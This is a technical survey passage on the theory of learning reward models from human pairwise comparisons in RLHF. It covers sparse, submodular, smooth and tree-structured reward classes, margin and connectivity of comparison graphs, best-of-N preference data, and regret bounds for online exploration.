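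Yao and colleagues trained only the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on human comparisons and froze the rest. That layer receives 2,048 features. The penalty raised accuracy on new pairs by at least 3 percent, compared with 0.9 percent when they trained the whole network. The frozen model's fitted reward used about 92 features after 800 comparisons and about 154 after 3,200, but they had weakened the penalty as the data grew, which by itself allows more features. The result supports the method but doesn't establish that a small, fixed set of features determines people's preferences.

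### Rewards on sets

A summary's reward may depend on which of m facts it contains. If every fact adds a fixed amount, the reward is linear, but facts often overlap. A reward is submodular if a fact never adds more to a larger collection than to a smaller collection inside it. Coverage functions are a special case in which each fact answers some of the reader's questions, and the reward is the total importance of the questions that at least one fact in the summary answers.

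Balcan, Vitercik and White (2016), in *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons*, study such rewards with noise-free comparisons. Their learner must predict which of two randomly drawn sets is better. For some classes, the guarantee covers only pairs in which one set's value is at least a given multiple of the other's. This multiple is called the separation, and a separation of 1 covers every pair. The last column omits constants and logarithmic factors, and ε is the permitted error rate.

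| Reward class | Separation | Example sets needed |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions among at most k facts | 1 | mᵏ/ε² |
| Coverage functions | 1 + ε | m³/ε⁵ |
| Submodular functions that never fall when a fact is added | √m | m/ε³ |

With 100 facts, the submodular guarantee covers only pairs in which one summary is worth at least ten times as much as the other. Competing summaries of the same post are rarely so unequal. The coverage guarantee is much more precise, but with ε = 0.05 its formula gives about 3 trillion example sets.

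All three results rely on the reward being close to linear in some sense. A reward with interactions among at most k facts is exactly linear if every combination of up to k facts is treated as a feature. With 100 facts, that means 5,050 features for k = 2 and 166,750 for k = 3. A submodular reward is everywhere within a factor of √m of some power of a linear function.

The learner uses this by sampling some sets as landmarks and sorting them. For every two landmarks, it looks for a plane with the sets worse than the lower landmark on one side and the sets better than the upper landmark on the other. Such a plane must exist if the landmarks' values differ by more than a factor of √m. The learner keeps only the planes from the closest pairs of landmarks for which it found one. To compare two new sets, it looks for one of these planes that separates them.

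Balcan and colleagues also prove that no learner with a polynomial number of examples can reduce the submodular separation much below m^(1/3)/log m. This result concerns very large m, since their construction produces no gap even with a million facts if the learner sees as many sets as there are facts. A stronger assumption can help much more than a better algorithm. For example, if every fact always adds at least half of what it would add alone, a separation of 2 is enough for any m.

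Noise-free comparisons still reveal only the order of the rewards. Suppose one reward equals the number of facts in a summary, another equals the square root of that number, and a third equals its square. These rewards have constant, diminishing and increasing returns, respectively, yet all three produce the same labels. The comparisons therefore can't confirm that returns diminish, as the guarantee assumes. The algorithm also outputs a rule for comparing two sets, not a score, so developers could not use that rule directly as the reward in RLHF.

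### Smooth rewards and neural networks

Another approach assumes only that similar inputs have similar rewards. The usual measure is Hölder smoothness, β. With β = 1, a small change in the input changes the reward by at most a proportional amount. A larger β means roughly that more derivatives of the reward are bounded.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, apply this to embeddings, lists of d numbers that a language model computes from a prompt and a response. A neural network maps each embedding to a reward. Up to logarithmic factors, they bound the error in the predicted probabilities, measured by a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, by

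n^(−(1+a)β/((1+a)β+d))

Here a describes how rarely the true probabilities come close to 0 or 1. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the squared error of the rewards themselves by n^(−β/(2β+d)) when the list of possible responses is fixed and finite. Both papers present their analysis as the first of its kind, but *Sample Complexity of Preference-Based Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Networks* (2023) had already studied rewards that neural networks learn from preferences.

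In both formulas, a larger d slows learning and a larger β speeds it up. To estimate a reward with β = 1 to within about 0.1 everywhere, the learner needs data in every cell of a grid with spacing 0.1. With ten inputs, that grid has 10¹⁰ cells. With β = 2, the learner can fit a slope within each cell, so a spacing of about 0.32 is enough and the grid has 100,000 cells. The next table shows by what factor the number of comparisons must grow to halve each bound, ignoring logarithmic factors.

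| Input dimension d | Smoothness β | Sun and colleagues, with a = 1 | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 2 | 11 | 128 |
| 100 | 2 | 67 million | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2,048 | 2 | 3 × 10¹⁵⁴ | 7 × 10³⁰⁸ |

A sharper proof would not remove the problem, because with a = 1 the exponent of Sun and colleagues is 2β/(2β+d), and no method can achieve a better one for estimating every smooth function from noisy measurements. If a reward model learns well from 2,048 inputs, the true reward must have more structure than smoothness. For example, it might depend on only a few directions in the embedding.

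The assumption can also be false. Changing one digit in a summary may barely move its embedding while making the summary false. If two responses have the same embedding but different true rewards, no function of the embedding can assign the correct reward to both.

Luo and colleagues also bound regret, the true reward lost by choosing the response with the highest fitted reward. If E is the squared error, their bound is of order E^(1/(3−2α)), where α is larger when the second-best response is rarely close to the best. This margin condition resembles the Tsybakov condition for linear rewards. With α = 0 and E = 0.0001, the bound is about 0.046, ignoring constant factors.

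A direct argument gives a faster rate than the published one. The learner picks a worse response only if the errors in the two fitted rewards add up to at least the true difference in reward. The average regret is therefore at most √(2E), or 0.014 in this example, without any margin condition. Adding the condition improves the exponent to 1/(2−α), so clear preferences do help.

The networks in the theorem are also impractically large. For ten inputs, β = 2 and the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released, the theorem prescribes a network about a million units wide and nearly 90,000 layers deep. In simulations with ten inputs, two possible responses and 16,384 training comparisons, Luo and colleagues tried networks with between 64 and about 20 million parameters. Regret first fell and then rose as the networks grew, but a broad range of sizes came close to the lowest regret.

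### Trees that people can read

A decision tree splits the inputs by simple rules, such as whether a summary exceeds 50 words, and gives the same reward to every input in the same leaf. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) proposed this class so that people could inspect what a system had learned. The class has no comparable sample-size theorem, and the method builds the tree one rule at a time, so it may miss the best tree.

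*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) tested trees of about 20 leaves on three simulated aircraft-handling tasks, with 1,000 artificial preferences for each. Loss was measured in true reward, on a scale where an agent trained on the true reward scores 0 and a random policy scores 1. The median loss was 0.12 for trees and 0.00 for neural networks on the first task, 0.04 and −0.03 on the second, and 0.05 and 0.01 on the third. The trees did worst on the first task, which has a simple linear reward, perhaps because a tree has to approximate a slope with steps. Their advantage was that people could find mistakes by reading the rules. One tree's rules showed that it had learned to penalise flying below an altitude of 50 but had not learned the ideal distance to another aircraft.

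### Why the bounds fail for large networks

The results for linear rewards apply to a large language model only if developers freeze everything except the final layer, which outputs the score and is often called a scalar head. Developers usually train the whole network, so the reward class includes every function its parameters can produce.

For a model with a billion 32-bit parameters, the finite-class formula gives an upper bound of about 340,000 on the error rate after 64,832 noise-free comparisons. No error rate exceeds 1, so this bound would hold whatever the learner did. Luo and colleagues' bound on sampling error also grows with the number of parameters, so it has the same problem at this scale.

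In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) look for a bound that developers can compute without measuring the complexity of the class. They assume that some setting θ* of the network's parameters gives the true reward, and bound the distance from θ* to the fitted parameters θ̂. A small change in the parameters changes the reward almost linearly, so gradients can replace the features of the linear theory. For each compared pair, the gradient gives the rate at which the reward difference changes with each parameter. Averaging the gradients' outer products gives a matrix Σ like the one for linear rewards, and κ is again its smallest eigenvalue.

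For nonlinear rewards, an earlier bound by Zhu and colleagues contains a term that remains even with unlimited data. The new bound tends to zero as the data grows, provided κ is positive. A second theorem uses Σ evaluated at the fitted parameters, which developers know, instead of at the true ones.

The proof shows that the weighted parameter error x satisfies

a₂x² − a₁x + a₀ ≥ 0

where a₀ shrinks as the data grow and a₂ reflects how far the network is from linear. This allows x to be either small or very large. Chen and colleagues exclude the large values by assuming that all permitted parameters lie in a sufficiently small ball. They also need limits on the network's first three derivatives throughout that ball, and the nonlinear result holds only beyond some unspecified number of comparisons. Developers can compute κ at the fitted parameters, but the full bound is much harder to obtain.

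The second bound is also loose. The smallest eigenvalue can't exceed the average one, which limits how good the bound can be. For a reward with 84 parameters, the bound requires at least 1.8 million comparisons to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that the typical error in a reward difference is at most about 1.

Chen and colleagues used a reward model of exactly this size for a simulated running robot. After 100 comparisons, it predicted 73 percent of preferences correctly. Adding 50 comparisons chosen at random raised its accuracy to 77 percent, while adding 50 chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96 percent. The eigenvalue was useful for choosing data even though the bound was vacuous.

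For a language model, κ is zero and the theorem gives no bound. One reason is that n comparisons can constrain the parameters in at most n directions, and the model has far more parameters than that. More data would not be enough, because nearly all language models use attention, in which products of "queries" and "keys" determine how much one word affects another. Doubling the weights that compute the queries and halving those that compute the keys leaves every output unchanged, so the parameters remain unknown in at least one direction however much data we collect.

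This ambiguity is harmless because developers need the right rewards, not the right parameters. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) bounds the error in reward differences directly. Suppose the reward class is bounded and convex, meaning that averaging two functions in the class always gives another function in it. Then any function whose expected loss is close to the lowest in the class must have reward differences close to those of the best function. Classes of fixed-size networks are generally not convex, and the result does not explain why training on limited data would reach a low expected loss.

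Developers can get an accuracy guarantee for a reward model with any number of parameters by testing the finished model on comparisons they kept out of training. With 10,000 independent test comparisons, the measured accuracy is within 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy with 95 percent confidence. The guarantee covers only new pairs like those in the test, and a policy trained on the reward may write very different responses.

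### A small class or a bias towards simple functions

A test can show that a large reward model predicts well, but not why. One explanation is that the class is effectively small, and another is that the class is huge but training tends to select simple functions from it. The two sparse methods illustrate the difference. Restricting the search to k nonzero weights makes the class smaller, while the ℓ1 penalty leaves every weight vector available but favors those with a small total absolute weight.

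The finite-class bound can allow for such a preference. Before seeing the data, give each reward function r a positive weight P(r), with the weights adding up to at most 1. For noise-free labels, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function that agrees with all n labels has an error rate of at most

(ln(1/P(r)) + ln(1/δ))/n

Equal weights give the earlier formula. A function can instead have weight 2⁻ᵇ, where b is the length in bits of its description in some code fixed in advance. With 64,832 comparisons and δ = 0.01, a function with a 10,000-bit description then has an error rate of at most 11 percent. The bound is still vacuous for a function that needs all 32 billion bits of the network's parameters. Both functions belong to the same class, so a bound that depends only on the number of functions in the class is the same for both.

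To use this bound for a real reward model, developers would have to show that the fitted function has a short description, for instance by compressing the network without changing how it ranks responses. They can't tell this from the number of parameters, because the length of the description depends on which function training finds.

A learner's bias towards simple functions does not make the true reward simple. If people's preferences depend on thousands of small considerations, a learner that favours short descriptions will leave many of them out until it has enough data to justify including them. Explaining the advantage of online methods by the simplicity of rewards therefore requires evidence about people's preferences as well as about training.

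## How does the choice of compared pairs affect what is learned?

A reward class that is easy to learn from some pairs can be impossible to learn from others. Suppose ten summaries of one post are split into two groups of five, and labelers only compare summaries in the same group. With enough labels, a learner can rank the summaries within each group, but it can't tell whether the best summary in one group beats the worst in the other, because adding 5 to every reward in one group doesn't change the reward difference between any compared pair.

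A single pair that links the groups would help, but every conclusion about how summaries in different groups compare would then depend on the labels for that pair. Pukdee and colleagues describe such problems for any reward class using two quantities, margin and connectivity.

### Margin and connectivity

The margin of a pair is the difference between the true rewards of its two responses. A learner orders a pair correctly if its error in the reward difference is smaller than the margin. An error of 0.3 cannot reverse a pair with a margin of 0.5, but it can reverse one with a margin of 0.1.

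Connectivity limits how large these errors can be on the responses that developers care about, which they describe by an evaluation distribution. Take any two reward functions f and g from the class, and let h = f − g be their disagreement. Connectivity is

λ = the smallest value, over all f and g, of [average of (h(x, y) − h(x, y′))² over the compared pairs] / [average variance of h(x, y) over the evaluation responses to a prompt]

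If λ is close to zero, two reward functions can agree on almost every compared pair and still disagree widely on the evaluation responses, so the labels provide little evidence about which is right. λ is exactly zero for the two separate groups of summaries.

The estimation bound assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the true reward is in the class, and that all rewards in the class lie between −B and B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared error in reward differences, over pairs of evaluation responses, is at most

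E = C/(c_B λ) · [ℜ + ln(1 + e^(2B)) √(ln(2/δ)/n)]

Here C is a constant and c_B = σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B)) is the slope of the logistic function at the largest possible reward difference. The Rademacher complexity ℜ measures how closely functions in the class can match random labels on the n compared pairs, and for simple classes it shrinks like 1/√n. Halving the connectivity doubles the bound.

The accuracy bound follows from this one. For every k > 0,

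accuracy ≥ (share of evaluation pairs with a margin of at least k) − E/k²

If the average squared error across pairs is E, at most a fraction E/k² of pairs can have an error of k or more. Smaller errors can't reverse a margin of k or more, so accuracy is at least the fraction of pairs with such margins minus E/k². Suppose 80 percent of pairs have margins of at least 0.5 and 60 percent have margins of at least 1. If E is 0.01, using k = 0.5 gives a guaranteed accuracy of at least 76 percent. If connectivity is 20 times lower, E rises to 0.2. The guaranteed minimum is then 0 percent using k = 0.5 and 40 percent using k = 1, both below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

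Larger margins help in this formula only up to a point. Multiplying all rewards by 5 makes k² 25 times as large, but if this raises B from 1 to 5, it also raises 1/c_B from about 10 to about 22,000. This limit is partly an artefact of the proof, which first bounds the error in reward values. When one side of a pair nearly always wins, the order is much easier to learn than the values.

### Ten summaries in a chain

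Connectivity has a simple form for a list of m responses to one prompt that the evaluation weights equally. Let w_ij be the share of comparisons that pair response i with response j, and let L be the Laplacian of this comparison graph, the matrix with −w_ij off the diagonal and diagonal entries that make each row sum to zero. The numerator of λ is then hᵀLh. If we shift h to average zero, its variance is ‖h‖²/m, so the smallest possible ratio is m times the second-smallest eigenvalue of L. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the differences between them.

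Suppose labelers compare ten summaries only with their neighbours in a chain, 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and so on. If each of the nine pairs gets a ninth of the comparisons, the second-smallest eigenvalue is 2(1 − cos 18°)/9, or 0.011, and connectivity is about 0.11. If they instead compare all 45 pairs equally often, the eigenvalue is 2/9 and connectivity is about 2.2, roughly twenty times as much. The chain has low connectivity because small disagreements between two reward functions on neighbouring summaries can add up to a large disagreement between the ends.

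*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) proved an earlier bound for such lists, with squared error in the rewards inversely proportional to the number of comparisons times this eigenvalue. By that bound, the chain needs about 20 times as many comparisons as the complete graph. The bound of Pukdee and colleagues covers many more classes but shrinks only like 1/√n, which raises the ratio to about 400.

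Both figures describe the worst case. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) bounds the error for each pair separately. It treats the graph as an electrical network in which more comparisons mean a lower resistance. With enough data, the squared error for a pair is roughly proportional to the effective resistance between its two responses, and resistances along a chain add up. Suppose the ten summaries have almost equal rewards and labelers make 900 comparisons. If the comparisons form a chain, the standard error of a reward difference is 0.2 for neighbours and 0.6 for the two ends. If they are spread evenly over all pairs, it is 0.2 for every pair. The chain's squared error is therefore 9 times as large for the two ends, but 3.7 times as large on average across pairs.

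In an experiment, Shah and colleagues assigned 140 online workers to five comparison graphs for each of three tasks: judging the areas of circles, people's ages and the distances between cities. Comparing all pairs generally gave the most accurate estimates and the chain the least accurate.

### Comparisons with a foregone conclusion

The advantage of comparing every pair depends on the size of the reward differences, which connectivity does not measure. Suppose the summaries form a chain from worst to best, with rewards 1 apart. Comparing neighbours gives informative labels because the better one wins only 73 percent of the time. The best summary beats the worst 99.99 percent of the time, so comparing those two provides almost no information. *Reviving The Classics* likens such a pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner.

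With 900 comparisons, the standard error of the estimated reward difference between the two ends is now about 0.68 with the chain and 0.66 with all pairs. The chain is more precise for neighbours, yet its connectivity is still 0.11, compared with 2.2 for all pairs. The bound of Pukdee and colleagues accounts for lopsided labels only through c_B, which is calculated as if every pair had the largest reward difference in the class.

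Chen's bound depends on the largest reward difference among the compared pairs, so a wide range of rewards across a long list doesn't weaken it if each comparison is between responses with similar rewards. The comparisons don't have to be as local as in the chain. Chen shows that, for a list of m responses, accuracy for distant responses is nearly as good as for nearby ones once each response is compared with others within about √m places of it in the ranking. For 100 responses, that means about ten places on either side. Developers would need a rough ranking before they could choose such pairs.

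### Linear rewards and other prompts

For linear rewards, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the matrix of feature differences in the compared pairs, after rescaling the features so that the evaluation responses vary equally in every direction. Because of this rescaling, the small eigenvalue of the dataset whose summaries differed by 0.5 in brevity but only 0.05 in accuracy is not a problem if the evaluation summaries are just as similar in accuracy. If they differ in accuracy by 0.5, connectivity is 100 times lower than in the first case.

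*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) uses the linear model to choose a whole set of pairs before labelling starts, on the grounds that waiting for labels before choosing each new pair is impractical.

Developers could also compare responses to different prompts, which would determine how the otherwise undetermined constants of those prompts differ. Sun and colleagues prove that such comparisons also increase the average difference in reward between the two responses, so labels are more often correct. In their Gaussian example, labelers choose the better response 67 percent of the time when both answer the same prompt. When the prompts differ, they choose it 73 percent of the time if average quality varies as much between prompts as the quality of responses varies within a prompt. *Reviving The Classics* reports that adding such pairs made labelling substantially more efficient.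 Both analyses assume that people can say whether a summary of one post is better than a summary of another, and that the same reward function governs those judgements.

### Tests with a known reward

Pukdee and colleagues also used their 16-item synthetic data to test both quantities. To change the margins, they replaced the rewards for each prompt with evenly spaced values in the same order. A network trained on these rank-normalized rewards ordered pairs much more accurately when data were scarce, especially pairs whose original rewards were close. This advantage shrank as the data grew. Developers can't do this directly because they would need to know the true order first.

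One experiment varied connectivity by drawing losing responses with probability proportional to exp(α r*), where r* is the true reward. A negative α gives mostly poor responses ("easy negatives"), and a positive α gives mostly good ones ("hard negatives"). Estimated connectivity was 3.3 when losing responses were drawn uniformly and peaked at 4.0 for α = −0.5. It fell to 0.03 for α = −16 and 0.006 for α = 16. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

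The easy negatives in this experiment differ from what developers usually mean by the term, because the winners are poor responses too. To keep the true reward fixed, the researchers had to draw winners in proportion to exp((α + 1)r*), which favors low-reward responses when α = −16. The experiment shows that comparing bad responses only with each other is a mistake, but it doesn't test the common practice of pairing a strong response with a weak one.

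Searching for the distribution of losers with the highest connectivity raised connectivity at every scale of the true reward, but it improved accuracy only when the rewards were far apart. When they were close together, the labels were too noisy for better-chosen pairs to help.

### Four real datasets

In a test on real preferences, Pukdee and colleagues froze the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained a linear reward on its embeddings. They used 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, SHP uses votes on Reddit answers, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They tested every reward on UltraFeedback pairs labelled by another reward model.

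| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The researchers conclude that accuracy requires both margin and connectivity. SHP has the smallest margin but yields higher accuracy than the two safety datasets, which they attribute to its higher connectivity. UltraFeedback has a larger margin than SHP and yields higher accuracy. This evidence is thin, because many patterns would fit four datasets and two explanatory quantities, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test set. HH-RLHF also yields slightly lower accuracy than PKU-SafeRLHF despite its larger margin and higher connectivity, though that difference is within the noise.

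Both the margin and connectivity measurements are open to doubt. The margins come from the fitted rewards, not the true one. A margin of 10 would mean that the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, far less often than people make mistakes, so these margins probably reflect how much training enlarged the weights. The connectivity measure in this experiment divides by the squared differences on the test pairs, so it should equal 1 when the training and test distributions are identical, but UltraFeedback scored 0.0009 against its own test set. Sampling noise may account for much of the gap, because the smallest of thousands of eigenvalues is hard to estimate from 10,000 pairs.

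### Which reward does best-of-N data teach?

Developers often sample N responses to a prompt from a base model, ask a judge to pick the best, and pair it with a rejected response from the same batch, either a random one or the worst. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data*, a May 2026 paper by the same three researchers, works out what is learned from such data if the judge always picks the response with the highest true reward.

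The simplest version draws the rejected response independently from the base model, which guarantees that a Bradley–Terry reward exists. Let F(y) be the probability that a base response is no better than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it is strictly worse. The best of N responses is y if all N are no better than y but not all are worse, which has probability P_N(y) = F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ. The reward that the data teach is

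r(x, y) = log [P_N(y)/P_base(y)]

This reward always ranks responses in the true order, but the differences between its values depend on N and the base model, not on how much better people find one response than another. If developers use it for RLHF with β = 1 and the base model as the reference policy, the exact solution is P_N. A single response from the trained policy would then have the same distribution as the best of N responses from the base model.

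If the rejected response is the worst of another N samples, the probability of being the worst replaces P_base(y) in the formula. For ten equally likely responses, the two versions give these reward differences:

| Pair | Random loser, N = 2 | Random loser, N = 8 | Worst-of-N loser, N = 2 | Worst-of-N loser, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and second-best | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| Fifth- and sixth-best | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
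| Second-worst and worst | 1.1 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 6.3 |

With random losers, the reward separates bad responses from each other much more sharply than it separates good ones. For large N, the margin grows like N log[F(y)/F(y′)], so it depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. The paper advises developers to shape the base model so that more of its responses fall between the ones they need to tell apart. This widens the margin, but the table shows that equal amounts of probability between two responses can produce very different margins.

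The rejected response usually comes from the same batch as the winner. The winner is then always truly better, so an unrestricted reward has no best fit, as with any noise-free labels. For a bounded, convex class of rewards, the paper proves that the best-fitting reward approaches the one from the independent version as N grows. The gap shrinks like 1/(N − 1) when the loser is picked at random and exponentially when it is the worst of N.

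### How large should N be?

The paper describes a trade-off in choosing N, since a larger N widens margins but concentrates comparisons on fewer pairs. As N grows, if losers are chosen at random, the comparison graph tends towards a star in which every other response is compared only with the best one. If the loser is always the worst of N, the graph tends towards a single pair, the best and worst responses.

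At large N, using the worst of N responses as the loser is more harmful than drawing the loser at random. For ten equally likely responses and independently drawn random losers, connectivity is 1.3 at N = 2 and never falls below 1.1, which is half the value for all pairs. Shah and colleagues count the star among the best designs, up to a constant factor. With worst-of-N losers, connectivity drops from 2.1 at N = 2 to below 0.003 at N = 16, because the middling responses almost never appear.

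Lopsided labels can weaken the guarantee more than lost connectivity does. The paper's accuracy bound requires the class to contain the reward that the data imply, and the range of that reward grows with N. In the example with random losers, the range grows from 2.9 at N = 2 to 17.9 at N = 8, which raises 1/c_B from about 21 to about 57,000,000. The wider margins improve the bound by a factor of only about 16.

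In synthetic experiments with independently drawn random losers, a larger N gave higher accuracy when there were few training pairs. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 did at least as well, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percent. On UltraFeedback prompts, a larger N also helped when there were few pairs, but N = 2 never became more accurate than larger N as pairs were added.

The researchers also changed the base distribution, using 512 pairs per dataset and N = 4. For safety, as they had predicted, adding low-scoring responses raised accuracy and adding high-scoring ones lowered it. For general instructions, they had recommended spreading responses across the middle and upper range of quality. Reducing the number of responses in that range improved accuracy, which supports the recommendation only if having fewer responses there counts as spreading them out.

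The paper recommends a large N when labels are scarce, partly because it counts only log₂ N comparisons for a knockout tournament to find the best of N responses. Such a tournament has log₂ N rounds but needs N − 1 comparisons. On UltraFeedback, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. A judge who compares two responses at a time would need 30,720 comparisons for the smaller dataset and 8,192 for the larger one. A large N therefore saves labelling effort only if the judge can pick the best of many responses at a glance, which may be possible with images but is harder with long texts.

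## What changes when the learner can ask for new comparisons?

In online learning with new labels, the learner can collect data on poorly connected pairs and on responses that nobody had sampled, which it can't do with a fixed dataset. In each round, it gets a prompt, generates two responses, receives a new judgement of which is better and refits its reward. Active queries already helped find the weights of a linear reward, but now the learner must also find good responses, which may be rare.

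### Regret

Researchers usually measure an online learner by its regret, the total amount by which it falls short of the best policy π* over T rounds:

Regret(T) = Σₜ [J(π*) − J(πₜ)]

Here J(π) is the average true reward of a policy, minus the KL penalty if there is one. A learner that falls short of the best policy by 0.1 in each of the first 100 rounds and matches it from then on has a regret of 10. Standard regret bounds grow like √T, which is 1,000 after a million rounds. Some newer ones grow like log T, which is about 14. Ignoring logarithmic factors, bringing the average shortfall per round down to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds under a √T bound and about 1/ε under a log T bound.

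The newer guarantees apply only to the objective with the KL penalty. Papers on them write η for 1/β, so a small η means a strong penalty. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on this objective may not have the best possible regret on the reward alone.

### The eluder dimension

Regret depends on how often new responses can surprise the learner. A response can surprise it if two reward functions in the class nearly agree on everything seen so far but disagree about this response. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every response can do this. In the definition that Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, use, there must be some ε′ ≥ ε such that for each item zᵢ in the sequence, the class contains functions f and g with

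√(Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (f(zⱼ) − g(zⱼ))²) ≤ ε′ and |f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ)| ≥ ε′

For comparisons, each z is a pair of responses and f(z) is the difference between their rewards.

For linear rewards with m features, the dimension is of order m, up to a logarithmic factor. If two linear functions agree exactly on some responses, they also agree on every response whose feature vector is a linear combination of those responses' feature vectors. A response can therefore surprise the learner only if its feature vector is not a linear combination of the earlier ones, which can happen at most m times. Allowing small disagreements adds the logarithmic factor. Let V be the sum of φφᵀ over the earlier responses, where φ is a response's feature vector, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. With a suitable multiple, any response that can surprise the learner multiplies the determinant of V by at least 3/2. If the features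 are bounded, the determinant after n responses is at most about (n/m)ᵐ, so the number of surprises is at most of order m log(1/ε).

### One good response in a million

Suppose a prompt has N = 2²⁰ possible responses, about a million, and exactly one is good. The reward class contains N functions, one for each response that could be the good one. Identifying the right function takes 20 bits, so 20 yes-or-no questions would be enough if the learner could ask whether the good response is in a given half of the list. Each response has a function that accepts it, but no function accepts more than one response. The class can therefore decide any single pair either way but cannot decide two pairs in all four ways, so its alignment dimension is 1.

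But each comparison involves only two responses. If neither is good, the learner has ruled out two of a million. Even if the judge reports when both are bad, the first comparison provides only about 0.00004 of the 20 bits on average. Without any hint about where to start, the learner needs about 262,000 comparisons on average. Bradley–Terry labels make this worse, because the learner can't tell a coin flip between two bad responses from a real preference.

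The eluder dimension does reflect this cost. It is about N, because any untried response could still be the good one. This agrees with the linear bound, since the class is linear with one feature for each response.

In the theorem of Hanneke and colleagues, the same difficulty appears in the assumption that the reference policy produces a good response with probability at least γ. With γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the learner needed 19 candidates. If the reference policy chooses uniformly among the million responses, γ is 1/N, and the same formula gives 3.9 million candidates. The alignment dimension is 1 in both cases because it measures only how hard it is to pick out the good response once it is among the candidates.

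### Optimism

The classical way to search is to give unfamiliar responses the benefit of the doubt. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, give a version for comparisons that repeats these steps:

1. Fit a reward function to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
2. For each response, work out how far the reward functions that still fit the data could disagree about it.
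3. Add a bonus to the fitted reward that grows with this disagreement.
4. Compute the policy that would be best if the raised reward were the true one.
5. Draw one response from this policy and one from the previous policy, and have a labeler compare them.

With high probability, the raised reward is at least as high as the true reward. If the policy then favours a response that turns out to be bad, the learner was uncertain about it, and the new label reduces that uncertainty. The eluder dimension limits how often this can happen.

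Ji and colleagues study the simplest case, with K responses and noisy numerical ratings instead of comparisons. Over T rounds, their bonus for a response that the learner has tried n times is √(2 log(TK/δ)/n). With 10 responses, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, the bonus is 0.64 after 100 tries and 0.064 after 10,000.

The KL penalty changes how the loss depends on errors in the learned reward. Without it, the best policy always gives the highest-reward response, so a small error can make the policy switch responses, and the loss is proportional to the error. With the penalty, the policy shifts smoothly, and near the optimum the loss is proportional to the square of the error. For example, suppose η = 1 and two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy. A learner that overestimates the reward of one by 0.1 loses about 0.0012, and halving the error reduces the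 loss to about 0.0003.

Let d_E be the eluder dimension and |R| the number of functions in the reward class. The squared bonuses sum to roughly d_E log |R| over all T rounds. With the penalty, regret is at most about η times that sum, which grows only logarithmically in T. Without the penalty, regret is on the order of the sum of the unsquared bonuses, which can be as large as √(T d_E log |R|).

For K responses and T rounds, Ji and colleagues prove that regret is at most of order ηK log²T when η is below √(T/K), and √(KT log T) when η is larger. Their lower bounds, of order ηK log T and √(KT), are smaller only by logarithmic factors. With 10 responses and a million rounds, the switch between the two bounds happens at η of about 316.

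Computing the bonus is hard because step 2 requires searching the reward class for every response. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, avoid the bonus by drawing a random function from those plausible given the data and acting as if it were true. Their regret bound grows like √T.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, add a single term to the DPO loss:

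α Σᵢ log π(ỹᵢ|xᵢ)

where the ỹᵢ are responses that the reference policy gave in earlier rounds. Minimizing this term moves probability away from what the reference policy usually writes and towards less familiar responses. In terms of the implicit reward, it raises the learner's estimate of the best achievable result relative to the reward of the reference policy's responses, which is also a form of optimism.

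### Turning comparisons into rewards

Reinforcement learning has many exploration algorithms for numerical rewards. Wang, Liu and Jin show how to reuse them by putting an interface between such an algorithm and the labelers.

The interface starts with a fixed baseline response and the full reward class. Whenever the algorithm needs the reward of a response, the interface computes the difference between that response's reward and the baseline's under each remaining reward function. If these differences agree to within a chosen tolerance, it returns one of them without new labels. Otherwise, labelers compare the response with the baseline many times, and the interface converts the share of wins into a reward difference. For example, a response that wins 60 percent of the time gets a difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The interface then discards every reward function whose total squared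 error on the differences collected so far is too large.

The algorithm needs only as many responses as it would with true numerical rewards. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of labels is of order

d_E²/(α²g²)

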